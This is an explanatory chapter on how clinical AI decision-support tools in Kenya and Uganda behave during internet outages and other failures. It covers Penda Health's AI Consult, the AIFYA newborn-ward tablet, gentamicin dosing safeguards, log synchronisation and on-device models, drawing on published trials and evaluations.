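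Many of the values a clinic's AI tool needs don't diverge far from the last reading on this timescale. A child's weight at noon is a good guide to their weight at six that evening. The stock of a medicine drifts further from the last report as patients use it, which is a problem for whoever allocates supplies on late data, but the drift is limited because stock can't fall below zero. The main concern is a patient who deteriorates fast, such as a newborn with a serious infection, because a reading from four hours ago may no longer be a useful guide to their condition.

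During an outage, a nurse at the bedside can still take a temperature, but the remote program stops receiving readings. It may not detect the loss if the last good reading stays on its screen. Each reading should therefore include the time it was taken, and the program should stop giving advice once the reading is older than the patient's condition allows. A tablet that displays old advice offline needs the same expiry time and must enforce it with its own clock.

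## A cloud model that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and together see more than a thousand patients a day. Clinical officers provide most of the care. After three years of training and a fourth under supervision, they diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no doctor to ask. Since early 2025, many have used AI Consult, a program that reads their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the program and what happened when officers started using it.

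AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, which was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2024 but has since been surpassed. Penda designed the tool so that it could switch models without changing the rest. The error rates below are for GPT-4o, but late and missing replies could affect any model accessed over the internet.

### The control structure

The patient is at the bottom of the diagram. The clinical officer, one level up, examines the patient, orders tests, prescribes and refers, and receives symptoms, vital signs and test results as feedback. The officer types all this into a cloud-hosted electronic record, which sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action for the officer to consider. Penda's quality team, at the top, sets the thresholds for each colour and coaches the officers. It can see more than 8,000 model calls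 a day, the final notes, staff safety reports, and the results of phone calls to patients eight days after the visit.

A check starts whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The reply takes one of three forms:

- Green is a tick, meaning that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
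- Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert from AI Consult interrupts the officer's typing. The system can require the officer only to stop and read, so the officer can acknowledge the alert and change nothing.

GPT-4o's process model, like the dosing tool's, is only the text it receives, here the notes and Penda's standing instructions. Korom and colleagues examined 12 safety reports from the rollout and found three in which the tool could not have helped, because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

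### What silence meant before the green tick

In an early version of the interface, a check that found nothing wrong produced no signal, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. The lack of a signal could mean that GPT-4o had found no problem, was still working, or had never received the notes. Penda added the green tick so that officers would not have to keep waiting.

The tick can appear only if the notes reached the model and the reply came back, so it shows both that the check ran and that it found no problem. A missing tick now means that no finished check covers this field, which an officer needs to know in an outage.

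However, none of the three colours stands for a failed check, so the officer has to notice that a small tick is absent. That is hard for someone who may be seeing five or six patients an hour, the pace that Vyonne Njeri, a Penda officer, describes in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A fourth signal would be safer. The officer's computer could show "not checked" if no reply came within, say, ten seconds, and it could do this without an internet connection.

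The tick is also much better evidence that the check ran than that the treatment is right. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate a sample of visits, and the physicians found treatment errors in 34% of those where the last treatment check was green and 68% of those where it was red. The colours are informative, but an officer who took green as approval would often be wrong.

Missing replies can also mislead the quality team. Its main measure is the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was red. A high share could mean that officers didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed. An outage could lower the share, because a check that never runs can't end in red. The team might then mistake a week of bad connections for an improvement in care, unless it also counts the expected replies that never arrived.

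### Advice that comes too late

Penda first considered running the check only when the officer sent the patient on to the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Advice should therefore reach the officer before the prescription is announced. This deadline is earlier than the time to loss, since a wrong drug does no harm until the patient takes it.

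The replies were also slow at first. During the first month of the rollout, Penda's staff shadowed officers at every clinic and found that many were getting feedback too late to be useful. Response times rose sharply with the number of simultaneous calls, a problem that had not appeared in testing before launch. Penda re-engineered the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

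An average response time can hide the slowest replies. If an officer fills in all five fields and 2% of replies come too late, independently of one another, about 10% of visits will have at least one late check (1 − 0.98⁵). Delays caused by load would probably cluster in the busiest hours, when officers have the least time to wait.

Penda also chose its model partly for speed. It judged that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, might handle hard questions better, but that a quick reply mattered more. In STPA terms, Penda accepted somewhat more cases of wrong advice in exchange for fewer cases of late advice, which seems reasonable for a visit of about ten minutes.

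Some checks ran late because certain officers were used to writing up their visits afterwards, not because of the network. A patient could collect a medicine before the officer had typed its name and the check had run. Penda coached these officers to type during the visit and wait for the check before taking the next step.

The two hazards from the dose example carry over with small changes. H-1 is now that a patient receives a treatment that is wrong for them, and H-2 that a patient goes without a treatment they need. The unsafe control actions might look like this:

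| Command | Does not come | Comes and does harm | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult shows a red alert | No alert appears when the prescription is dangerous (H-1) | The alert leads the officer to drop a treatment that the patient needs (H-2) | The alert appears after the patient has taken the drug (H-1) | The pop-up blocks the record while the officer is ordering urgent treatment (H-2) |
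| AI Consult shows a green tick | No tick appears while an officer is holding back urgent treatment until it does (H-2) | A tick appears when the prescription is dangerous (H-1) | A tick for an earlier draft arrives after the officer has changed the drug (H-1) | The tick stays on the screen after the officer changes the dose (H-1) |
| The pharmacy hands over the drug | The pharmacy holds back an urgent drug because no reply has come (H-2) | The pharmacy hands over a drug that is dangerous for this patient (H-1) | The pharmacy hands over the drug before the check returns, and the reply is red (H-1) | The pharmacy keeps supplying repeat doses after the officer has stopped the drug (H-1) |

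Most of these entries are possibilities, not reported events. The best-documented entry is a drug reaching the patient before the check. The possibility that a tick refers to an earlier draft is worth testing, because the checks run in the background while the officer keeps typing, and replies could arrive in a different order from the requests. Labelling each reply with the version of the notes it refers to would prevent this confusion.

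In the most serious case during the rollout, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the infant's breathing. The infant died. It is unclear whether the officer saw any of the alerts, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts were not reliably visible and the software did not yet track whether officers acknowledged them. A log of GPT-4o's replies would not have shown this problem, so a test of whether a remote check works has to include what appears on the officer's screen.

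### Lost link, slow link, failed record

An officer can lose the check in several ways, which have different effects on the rest of the visit:

| What fails | The record | The AI check | Nearest evidence on what staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own link | Normally stops, since it is in the cloud | Stops | Complaints that the tool is hard to use without a network |
| The link is slow, or the service is overloaded | Works, perhaps slowly | Comes late | Officers left about as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who saw none |
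| The record system, with the link up | Stops | Stops, because it gets its notes from the record | None |
| GPT-4o, or the record's connection to it | Works | Stops | The control arm of the 2026 trial |

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account from staff. It draws on the views of 42 Penda staff about an older version of AI Consult, in which the officer pressed a button to ask for advice. Unreliable internet frequently delayed the advice, and one clinician said the tool became difficult "when there's no network or the system hangs". Nine staff felt that building the tool into the record had created an unhelpful dependence on the record. Obong’o and colleagues recommend contingency plans for technical disruptions but don't describe any at Penda. It would be useful to know whether officers switch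 to paper when the record is unavailable, and whether anyone later enters and checks those notes.

The button's one advantage in an outage was that an officer who pressed it and got no response knew the check had failed. But even after eight months, officers used it in fewer than half of visits, partly because they didn't ask for help when they felt confident. The current version checks every visit automatically. This is surely better overall, but a failure is easier to miss because the officer doesn't start the check.

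Some failures don't depend on the connection. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool triggered inconsistently at times during the first month. To an officer, this would look the same as a brief loss of connection.

### Whether the check helps

The harm from losing the check depends on how much the check helps. The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", sending the notes to GPT-4o and logging the replies without showing them to the officer. A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment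 error for every 14 visits.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. They were judging written notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than in care. At the eight-day call, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

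In the first month, replies were late, red alerts were not always visible, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda's coaching hadn't started yet either, so the small reduction can't be attributed to the delays alone. Still, if a slow link delays replies too much, the tool may be little more useful than if it were switched off.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. In the trial, 52 officers used the tool and 51 worked without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed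 for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio, which is adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, is below 1 and so favours the tool. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic, for example, and only 90 of the 675 at another. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect where the officers with the tool worked. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public corresponds to the adjusted odds ratio, not the raw rate. Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH, one of the trial's authors, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect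 a meaningful difference.

The trial also examined whether officers act on red alerts, the strongest signal. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 28% of cases. Even with a perfect connection, officers would therefore not fully follow most of the advice in red alerts.

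Officers may follow the model's bad advice more readily than its good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used the push-button version. Physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. Officers adopted 58% of these recommendations at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. One likely reason is that in many of the most serious cases the model endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, and going along with that takes no effort. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. An outage would evidently remove some bad advice along with the good.

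### What the control arm implies about an outage

The trial's control arm resembles one kind of outage, though neither study was designed to test outages. Officers in that arm used the same record with AI Consult switched off, which is much like working when the record is available but GPT-4o is unreachable. The harm from losing the tool in such an outage should be about as large as the benefit of having it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that benefit at five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to one more.

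A short outage of the model alone is probably a minor problem for the average patient, but the harm from frequent outages would add up. A Penda clinic sees roughly 70 patients a day, so it would have about one extra treatment failure for every three days without the tool on the central estimate, and fewer than one a day at the upper end of the interval. Losing the tool across the whole network for 10% of a year would affect about 40,000 visits and cause about 200 extra failures, or up to 520.

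This bound is narrow. Both arms had a working record, so the trial can't show what happens when the clinic's own link or power fails and the record becomes unavailable too. It also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, who have the shortest time to loss. Officers in the control arm knew that nothing was checking their work, whereas an officer in an outage may assume that the check is still running. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms.

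The trial may also understate the tool's benefit, and therefore how much clinics lose when it is unavailable, because officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could pick up ideas from each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Officers rarely followed red alerts in full. If better coaching changes that, clinics will lose more in an outage than they did in 2025.

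All of this evidence comes from urban, private clinics with regular audits and comparatively good infrastructure. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in places with weaker support. If so, a rural clinic might lose more with each hour of outage and would probably have more of those hours.

AI Consult's fallback is to let the officer carry on if no reply comes. This seems much safer than stopping all care until the link returns, since about 98% of patients in the control arm had no treatment failure. A clinic could make exceptions for the riskiest prescriptions. One safety report from the shadow-mode group concerned a newborn's unsafe prescription, which the hidden alerts had flagged. The pharmacy could hold drugs for newborns and pregnant women until a reply arrives or a second officer signs, which needs no link. Urgent drugs would need a way around the hold.

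A check that arrives after the patient has left can still help, though not if a child needs oxygen within minutes. Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, and Njeri listened to his chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If the link had been down, the boy would probably have gone home, but an alert that evening could have prompted a phone call and a second visit. Penda already phones patients after their visits. It could run the missed checks once the link is back and call the patients whose results are red, if an officer first confirms that the advice still applies.

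### Whether officers lose skill

A harder objection to the control-arm argument is that officers who have come to rely on the tool might do worse in an outage than officers who never had it.

The control arm probably included many former users. Penda had offered the push-button version at all its clinics in 2024, and about half the officers in the 2025 study had the current version until four days before the trial began. The control arm is therefore more like clinicians working through an outage than a group of newcomers would be. But the trial's main comparison doesn't separate former users from the rest, and a few months of use may be too short to weaken anyone's skills.

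The best-known evidence of skill loss is from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network).

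The study was observational, and its two periods involved different patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Sánchez also treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

A later trial did not confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

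| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure from Budzyń and colleagues was 0.69, below that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in the Norwegian group. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone. On balance, the colonoscopy evidence makes a large, general loss of skill less likely than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

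We also don't know how well colonoscopy predicts what would happen at Penda. The colonoscopy software points to growths while the doctor is still looking, whereas AI Consult comments after the officer has written something down. Having to commit to an opinion first may protect skill. The Penda data suggest some learning. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50% among the others. Some officers with the tool may only have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up, and they had it throughout, so the figures don't show how they would manage without it.

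Clinics can also lose habits that protected patients before the tool arrived. Thirteen of the staff interviewed by Obong'o and colleagues felt that AI Consult had reduced the time spent getting second opinions from coworkers. This saves time on a normal day, but a coworker in the next room is a local control that is still available during an outage. Officers who have stopped asking may not think to start again when the tool goes down. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Time that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

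Penda could measure the effect directly, since its software already has a shadow mode. On randomly chosen days, it could hide the alerts from experienced users and compare their hidden red alerts with the first-check alerts from their ordinary days. Hiding a warning about a dangerous prescription would be hard to justify, so someone at the clinic would have to watch the log and step in when a patient was at risk. Officers would know that they would see no alerts on those days, so the exercise would test their skill and also prepare them for real outages.

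## An offline-first tool on Kenyan newborn wards

AI Consult needs the internet for every check. Newborn wards in Bungoma County, in rural western Kenya, have tried AIFYA, a tablet tool meant to keep working offline. A nurse or clinician enters a baby's vital signs, gestational age (how far along the pregnancy was at birth) and other observations, and AIFYA returns a prioritized checklist for assessment, diagnosis and treatment. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, describe an "offline-first" design and report that 35% of sessions ran fully offline because of intermittent internet.

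AIFYA combines a database of Kenya's national newborn protocols with a fine-tuned language model, one that developers have trained further for a particular job. The model is of the GPT-4 type, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so AIFYA's error rates, like AI Consult's, are a poor guide to those of a tool built today.

### What the evaluation found

The evaluation ran from September 2024 to June 2025. Fifty staff took a two-day course and had to score at least 80% in a test before using the tool. Two neonatologists, doctors who specialise in newborns, rated AIFYA's output in 118 scenarios, and a third settled their disagreements.

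| What the reviewers rated | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, 118 scenarios | 88 (75%) | 18 (15%) | 12 (10%) |
| Recommendations, 40 complex dosing and fluid scenarios | 30 (75%) | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) |
| Citations of the protocols, 118 scenarios | 113 (96%) | Does not apply | 5 (4%) |

"Partly correct" meant safe but incomplete or not the best option, and "incorrect" meant potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. Most dosing disagreements were about weight adjustments for extremely preterm babies. The team chose the scenarios to cover common conditions and a range of difficulty, so the 10% figure isn't an estimate of how often AIFYA gave bad advice in everyday use.

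Thirty recommendations were not fully correct, but only five citations were wrong, so at least 25 of the 30 had citations that the reviewers accepted. A protocol page can support a recommendation in general even when the recommendation is wrong for a particular baby.

The paper gives 550 cases in some places and 532 in others, and it puts the number of facilities at two, three or four. The most believable figures are 532 cases at three hospitals, because a table breaks them down into 452 at Bungoma County Referral Hospital, 58 at Webuye and 22 at Kimilili. About 85% of the cases come from one large hospital. The study had no control group, and it didn't measure whether staff followed the advice or whether babies did better.

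### What produced advice offline

According to Kuria and colleagues, the tablet stores each patient's data and synchronises with a cloud server when the internet returns. They don't say what, if anything, produced recommendations in the 35% of sessions without internet, and they don't report accuracy separately for those sessions. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on AIFYA. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's parameters, so GPT-4 can't have been running on the tablet. Two funders' descriptions, Grand Challenges' *Aifya* and Science for Africa Foundation's *Jesse Gitaka*, mention GPT-4 but no offline mode, and no other public account seems to establish whether or how the tool made recommendations offline.

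The tablet may have had its own source of advice, either a smaller language model or a set of fixed rules. If so, the 75% could be an average of two quite different tools. If, for example, 35% of the reviewed scenarios came from offline sessions and the remote model was right 85% of the time, the offline source would have been right only 56% of the time. But if the offline source used fixed rules, it could have been the better of the two on doses, because fixed rules produce only the doses written into them. *Implementation of a Newborn Clinical Decision Support Software (NoviGuide)* (2021) describes a Ugandan tablet tool built on fixed algorithms. Its emergency section includes only problems for which the baby's current weight is enough to generate the guidance. A fallback like that covers fewer conditions, but experts can check every answer in advance. Whichever kind of fallback the tablet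 used, the screen would have to show which source was giving the advice.

Another possibility is that offline sessions produced no new AI advice. Staff could still have entered data, and perhaps used the dose calculator and read the protocols. The 75% would then apply only to sessions with an internet connection, because the team selected cases that had complete AI output. The tool would give no wrong advice offline, but a nurse who needed advice would get none. Advice might also arrive late. If the server processes stored cases after synchronisation, a checklist based on Monday's vital signs could appear on Wednesday, when the baby's condition has changed.

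The description of the design covers only storage and synchronisation, which fits the second possibility better. But Kuria and colleagues present the 35% as evidence that the design "ensured continuity of service", which would be an odd claim if a third of sessions had gone without advice. Anyone with one of the tablets could check in a few minutes by switching it to flight mode, entering a record for an invented baby and seeing whether a new checklist appears.

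### Seven hazard controls with the link down

AIFYA has several hazard controls, and they need different things in order to act:

| Hazard control | What it needs | With the link down |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory clinician review | A charged tablet, a clinician and a recommendation | Works if the tablet produces advice, and otherwise has nothing to review |
| Dose calculator with range checks | The baby's true weight and age, and dose limits on the tablet | Should work, since it is simple arithmetic |
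| Red-flag alerts | Vital signs, and thresholds on the tablet | Fixed thresholds should work, but alerts from the remote model stop |
| Links to protocol pages | A copy of the protocols | Work only if the copy is on the tablet |
| Logging | Battery and free storage | Works, but nobody elsewhere can see the entries |
| Supervisor audit | Synchronised logs and someone to read them | Stops until the link returns |
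| Protocol updates | A download | Stop, so the tablet keeps the old version |

Kuria and colleagues don't say where the calculator, the alerts and the protocol pages are stored, so the last column shows what a sensible design would allow.

A red-flag alert prompts staff to escalate urgently, often by phoning a senior doctor or sending the baby to a bigger hospital. The alert may be a local control, but this help comes from outside the ward. The alert would be more useful offline if it also showed the nurse what to do until someone answers.

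Wards need a copy of the protocol pages stored on the tablet, because the web version, though current, is unreachable in an outage. The stored copy goes out of date, so its date must be visible. Kenya's health ministry launched the newborn protocols in November 2022 as electronic documents with hyperlinks, and the expert panel that validated them recommended electronic publication to allow timely updates, according to *Developing context-sensitive, comprehensive newborn care protocols* (Irimu, Gicheha and colleagues, 2025). An update also has to reach the dose limits and any offline rules at the same time, or the range check could reject a dose that the new protocol recommends. Like these updates, recalling a faulty version of an on-device model depends on the internet connection.

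### One wrong dose

The antibiotics gentamicin and penicillin are Kenya's first-line treatment for newborns with suspected sepsis. Too much gentamicin for too long can damage the kidneys and hearing, and too little is less effective against the infection. Tuti, Aluvaala and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of an audit and feedback intervention to reduce gentamicin prescription errors* that 439 of 3,135 gentamicin prescriptions (14%) at 20 Kenyan hospitals over three months had a dose more than 20% above or below the guideline amount per kilogram. That is about one error per hospital every four days. None of these hospitals had electronic prescribing for inpatients, so no software checked the doses.

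Suppose a baby on a ward that uses AIFYA weighs 1.2 kg and the protocol calls for 3 mg per kilogram once a day (the rates here are only illustrative). The right dose is 3.6 mg, and a 20% margin allows 2.9 to 4.3 mg. At two o'clock on Monday morning, while the link is down, the tool wrongly applies a rate of 5 mg per kilogram meant for larger babies and suggests 6 mg. The junior clinician on duty acknowledges the suggestion.

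A range check on the tablet can stop this dose at once, because 6 mg is above the limit. The check has to run automatically on the model's suggestion, because a calculator that staff must open themselves would help only those who already doubted the dose.

Without the range check, the nurse gives 6 mg on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The link comes back on Wednesday afternoon and the log reaches the server. Someone who read it that evening could still prevent a fourth overdose, but audits are rarely that fast. In the hospitals that Tuti and colleagues describe, a clerk extracts the data after the baby has been discharged, and the ward gets a report every three months. Such an audit can only protect later babies, for example by getting the 5 mg rule corrected.

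Some evidence suggests that audits do help later patients. *Auditing use of antibiotics in Zimbabwean neonates* (Heys, 2020) reports that the share of babies prescribed antibiotics at admission fell from 98% to 51% five months after an audit and a training programme. This before-and-after comparison measured whether doctors prescribed antibiotics, not whether they got the dose right. The Kenyan error rate was 14% even though the hospitals were already getting quarterly reports on their dosing. *Using a common data platform to facilitate audit and feedback* (2018) reports a lower rate for Kenyan newborns, with 4.4% overdosed and 2.4% underdosed, so the problem may vary a lot between wards.

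Range checks can also miss a mistyped weight. If the clinician types 2.1 kg instead of 1.2 kg, the tool may treat the baby as a larger newborn and suggest 10.5 mg, nearly three times the right dose. The range check uses the same wrong weight, so it accepts the dose, making this a common-cause failure of the model and the check. Because no baby gains 900 grams overnight, the tablet could catch the error offline by comparing the new weight with the previous day's.

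Errors can also happen after the tool displays the dose. *Variation in Gentamicin Dosing and Monitoring in Pediatric Units* (2017) describes a three-year-old in Australia for whom a doctor charted 75.6 mg of gentamicin. A nurse misread this as 756 mg and gave ten times the dose. Staff found the mistake three days later, when they measured the drug level in the child's blood. The child had a temporary kidney injury and recovered. None of the Kenyan hospitals used that test routinely, so the same error might never be found there.

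A blocked dose also delays treatment. *Errors in Antimicrobial Prescription and Administration in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (2022) cites a recommendation to give patients with sepsis their first antibiotic within an hour of arrival. Staff using AIFYA took a median of 23 minutes from triage to the first documented decision, which leaves about 37 minutes to resolve a blocked dose and prepare the drug. The warning should therefore show the permitted range, so the clinician can correct the dose without waiting for anyone remote.

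### How a stored log reaches a supervisor

Systems like AIFYA's use a method called store-and-forward. AitaHealth, a South African app for community health workers, also has it, as *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and implementation fidelity* (2026) describes. Designs differ, but a careful one works roughly like this:

1. The clinician accepts, changes or rejects a recommendation. The tablet immediately writes an entry to its own storage, with the patient's details, the suggestion, the clinician's choice, the time and the software version.
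2. The tablet gives the entry a unique number and puts it in a queue of unsent entries.
3. When the link returns, the tablet sends the queue to the server.
4. The server saves each entry and sends back a receipt. Only then does the tablet mark the entry as sent.
5. If a receipt gets lost, the tablet sends the entry again, and the server uses the number to discard the duplicate.
6. The entry appears on the supervisor's screen.

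AitaHealth's supervisors have a web portal for "real-time oversight", but the portal can show only what the devices have sent, so it should also show when each device last made contact.

Kuria and colleagues don't discuss what happens if a tablet breaks, is stolen or never charges again, in which case any entries still in its queue are lost. Bungoma's main hospital entered about 1.5 cases a day, so if all of them were on one tablet, a week offline would put about ten babies' records at risk. The losses also bias the audit. A tablet is most likely to have a long queue after a long outage, so the lost sessions are disproportionately those in which the other controls were weakest. Numbering lets the server detect a gap in the middle of a sequence, but not missing entries after the last one it received. Copying the queue to another tablet over the ward's own Wi-Fi would help and needs no internet,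 but the router needs power.

A tablet whose battery has run completely flat may restart with the wrong date, and it can't correct it without a connection. Events then appear in the wrong order in the log, so an auditor might conclude that a nurse gave a dose before anyone prescribed it. A tablet that calculates a baby's age from its own clock could also choose the wrong gentamicin dose, because Kenyan doses depend on age since birth as well as weight. Asking staff to confirm the date after every restart would prevent most of these errors.

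Records can also conflict when tablets are offline. Suppose a nurse records on one tablet that a baby has had today's gentamicin. A second offline tablet still shows the dose as due, so a colleague gives it again. The double dose will show up only later, when the tablets synchronise, and it may not show up at all if the server keeps only the newest version of each record and one tablet's clock is wrong. Each drug dose should be a separate entry that can't be overwritten, and the server should refer conflicting records to a person.

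Paper charts add another version of the record. Strathmore University's *Summary of Neonatal Risk Project Findings* (2026) lists staff shortages, unreliable electricity and internet, and continued reliance on mixed paper and digital systems among the barriers to newborn decision tools in Kenya. During an outage, though, a single paper chart at the cot may be the safest place to record doses, because everyone on the ward reads the same sheet. Staff can copy the doses into the tablets later.

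### Whether the clinician at the cot is enough

AIFYA doesn't let staff continue until they have acknowledged, modified or rejected each recommendation. This review works without an internet connection, so it may partly make up for the loss of remote supervision. The clinician can see and touch the baby, whereas the tool has only what somebody typed in. Checking an answer is also easier than producing one. A clinician who doesn't remember the gentamicin rate can still open the linked page and see that the suggestion doesn't match it.

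However, the reviewer is often the person who needed the advice. Tuti and colleagues report that junior clinicians do 80% of the admitting and prescribing in their 20 hospitals, rotate every three months and, until recently, tended to have little training in newborn care. A typical unit has one paediatrician, who may also cover other wards, and two nurses at night. The protocol link doesn't fully make up for inexperience, since most of AIFYA's flawed recommendations had an acceptable citation. The reviewer still has to judge whether the cited page applies to this baby, which is the kind of judgement juniors have had the least chance to develop.

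The reviewer and the tool are also likely to fail on the same patients. AIFYA's dosing errors clustered among extremely preterm newborns. Suppose, using invented rates, that clinicians catch 80% of wrong doses for larger newborns but only 20% for extremely preterm ones. If ten wrong doses were spread in proportion to admissions, nearly all would be for larger newborns and about two would get through. If eight of the ten were for extremely preterm newborns, about seven would get through.

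Agweyu and colleagues found similar evidence at Penda, where clinical officers using an earlier version of AI Consult adopted harmful recommendations more often than beneficial ones. AIFYA's users seem aware of this danger. Of 33 surveyed, 79% called human oversight very or extremely important, and 52% worried about relying too much on the technology, which was the most common concern.

AIFYA's logs record every acknowledgement, change and rejection, so the team could use them to check how good the staff's review is. The neonatologists identified 12 incorrect recommendations. If those came from real cases on the wards, the team could look up how many the staff had rejected. Twelve is a small number, but it would still be informative to learn that staff had rejected two of them, or ten. The team could also check whether staff reject fewer recommendations when they are offline.

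On present evidence, clinician review is a useful local control but not sufficient, especially when a junior clinician is working alone at night. Automatic range checks should support it. The tablet could also require the clinician to enter their own dose before it shows its suggestion, which would reveal any disagreement between the two. For the riskiest cases, a second person should check the weight and the dose against a printed table. If only two nurses are on duty at night, this check occupies both of them for a minute or two, so a ward might reserve it for drugs like gentamicin and for babies born extremely preterm.

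## Models run on the clinic's own device

A clinic that keeps a language model on its own phone or laptop can get advice during an outage. Open-weight models make this possible, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer. But if the model turns out to be dangerous during an outage, neither the developer nor anyone else outside the clinic can correct it or switch it off until the connection returns, and it can keep giving advice in the meantime.

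### One field test and three prototypes

It is unclear whether AIFYA gave advice offline and, if so, what produced it. EaseHealth, an Android app from Crane AI Labs, does run its model on the phone. The model is a fine-tuned version of MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google with about four billion parameters. According to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda*, Crane tested the app for five days at 15 health facilities in Luweero District. It ran on Samsung A16 phones with 8 GB of memory and took about 40 seconds per answer once the model had loaded. The 268 health workers who agreed to take part recorded a little over 87 assessments, all offline.

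That is just over one assessment per facility per day, so most participants probably never used the app on a case. The test showed that the app works without an internet connection, but Google gives no figures on whether its advice was right. Crane reduced false statements by 62% through better instructions and filtering, but without the starting rate we can't tell how many remained. In the one case Google describes, the app flagged a risk of eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy) during a difficult four-hour delivery. The midwife ran the checks and ruled it out. The false alarm was reasonable to raise, and it did no harm because she could check it on the spot.

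Three other projects have published more about speed and accuracy but have little or no experience with patients. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) describes the Nigerian organisation HelpMum's assistant for mothers and community health workers. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) covers a tool that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, and *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic aid for Ugandan health centres.

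| Tool | Device | Model | Time per answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EaseHealth | Phone, 8 GB | MedGemma 4B | About 40 s | 87 or more assessments at 15 facilities |
| HelpMum's assistant | Phone, 6 GB | Gemma 4 E2B | 14 s | 150 written questions; nine requests timed on the phone |
| MAM-AI | Tablet, 16 GB | Gemma 4 E4B | 43 s, or 19 s using the graphics chip | Written questions only |
| Aletheia | Laptop, 8 GB | Qwen2.5-3B | 40–60 s for each of three stages | Ten written cases |

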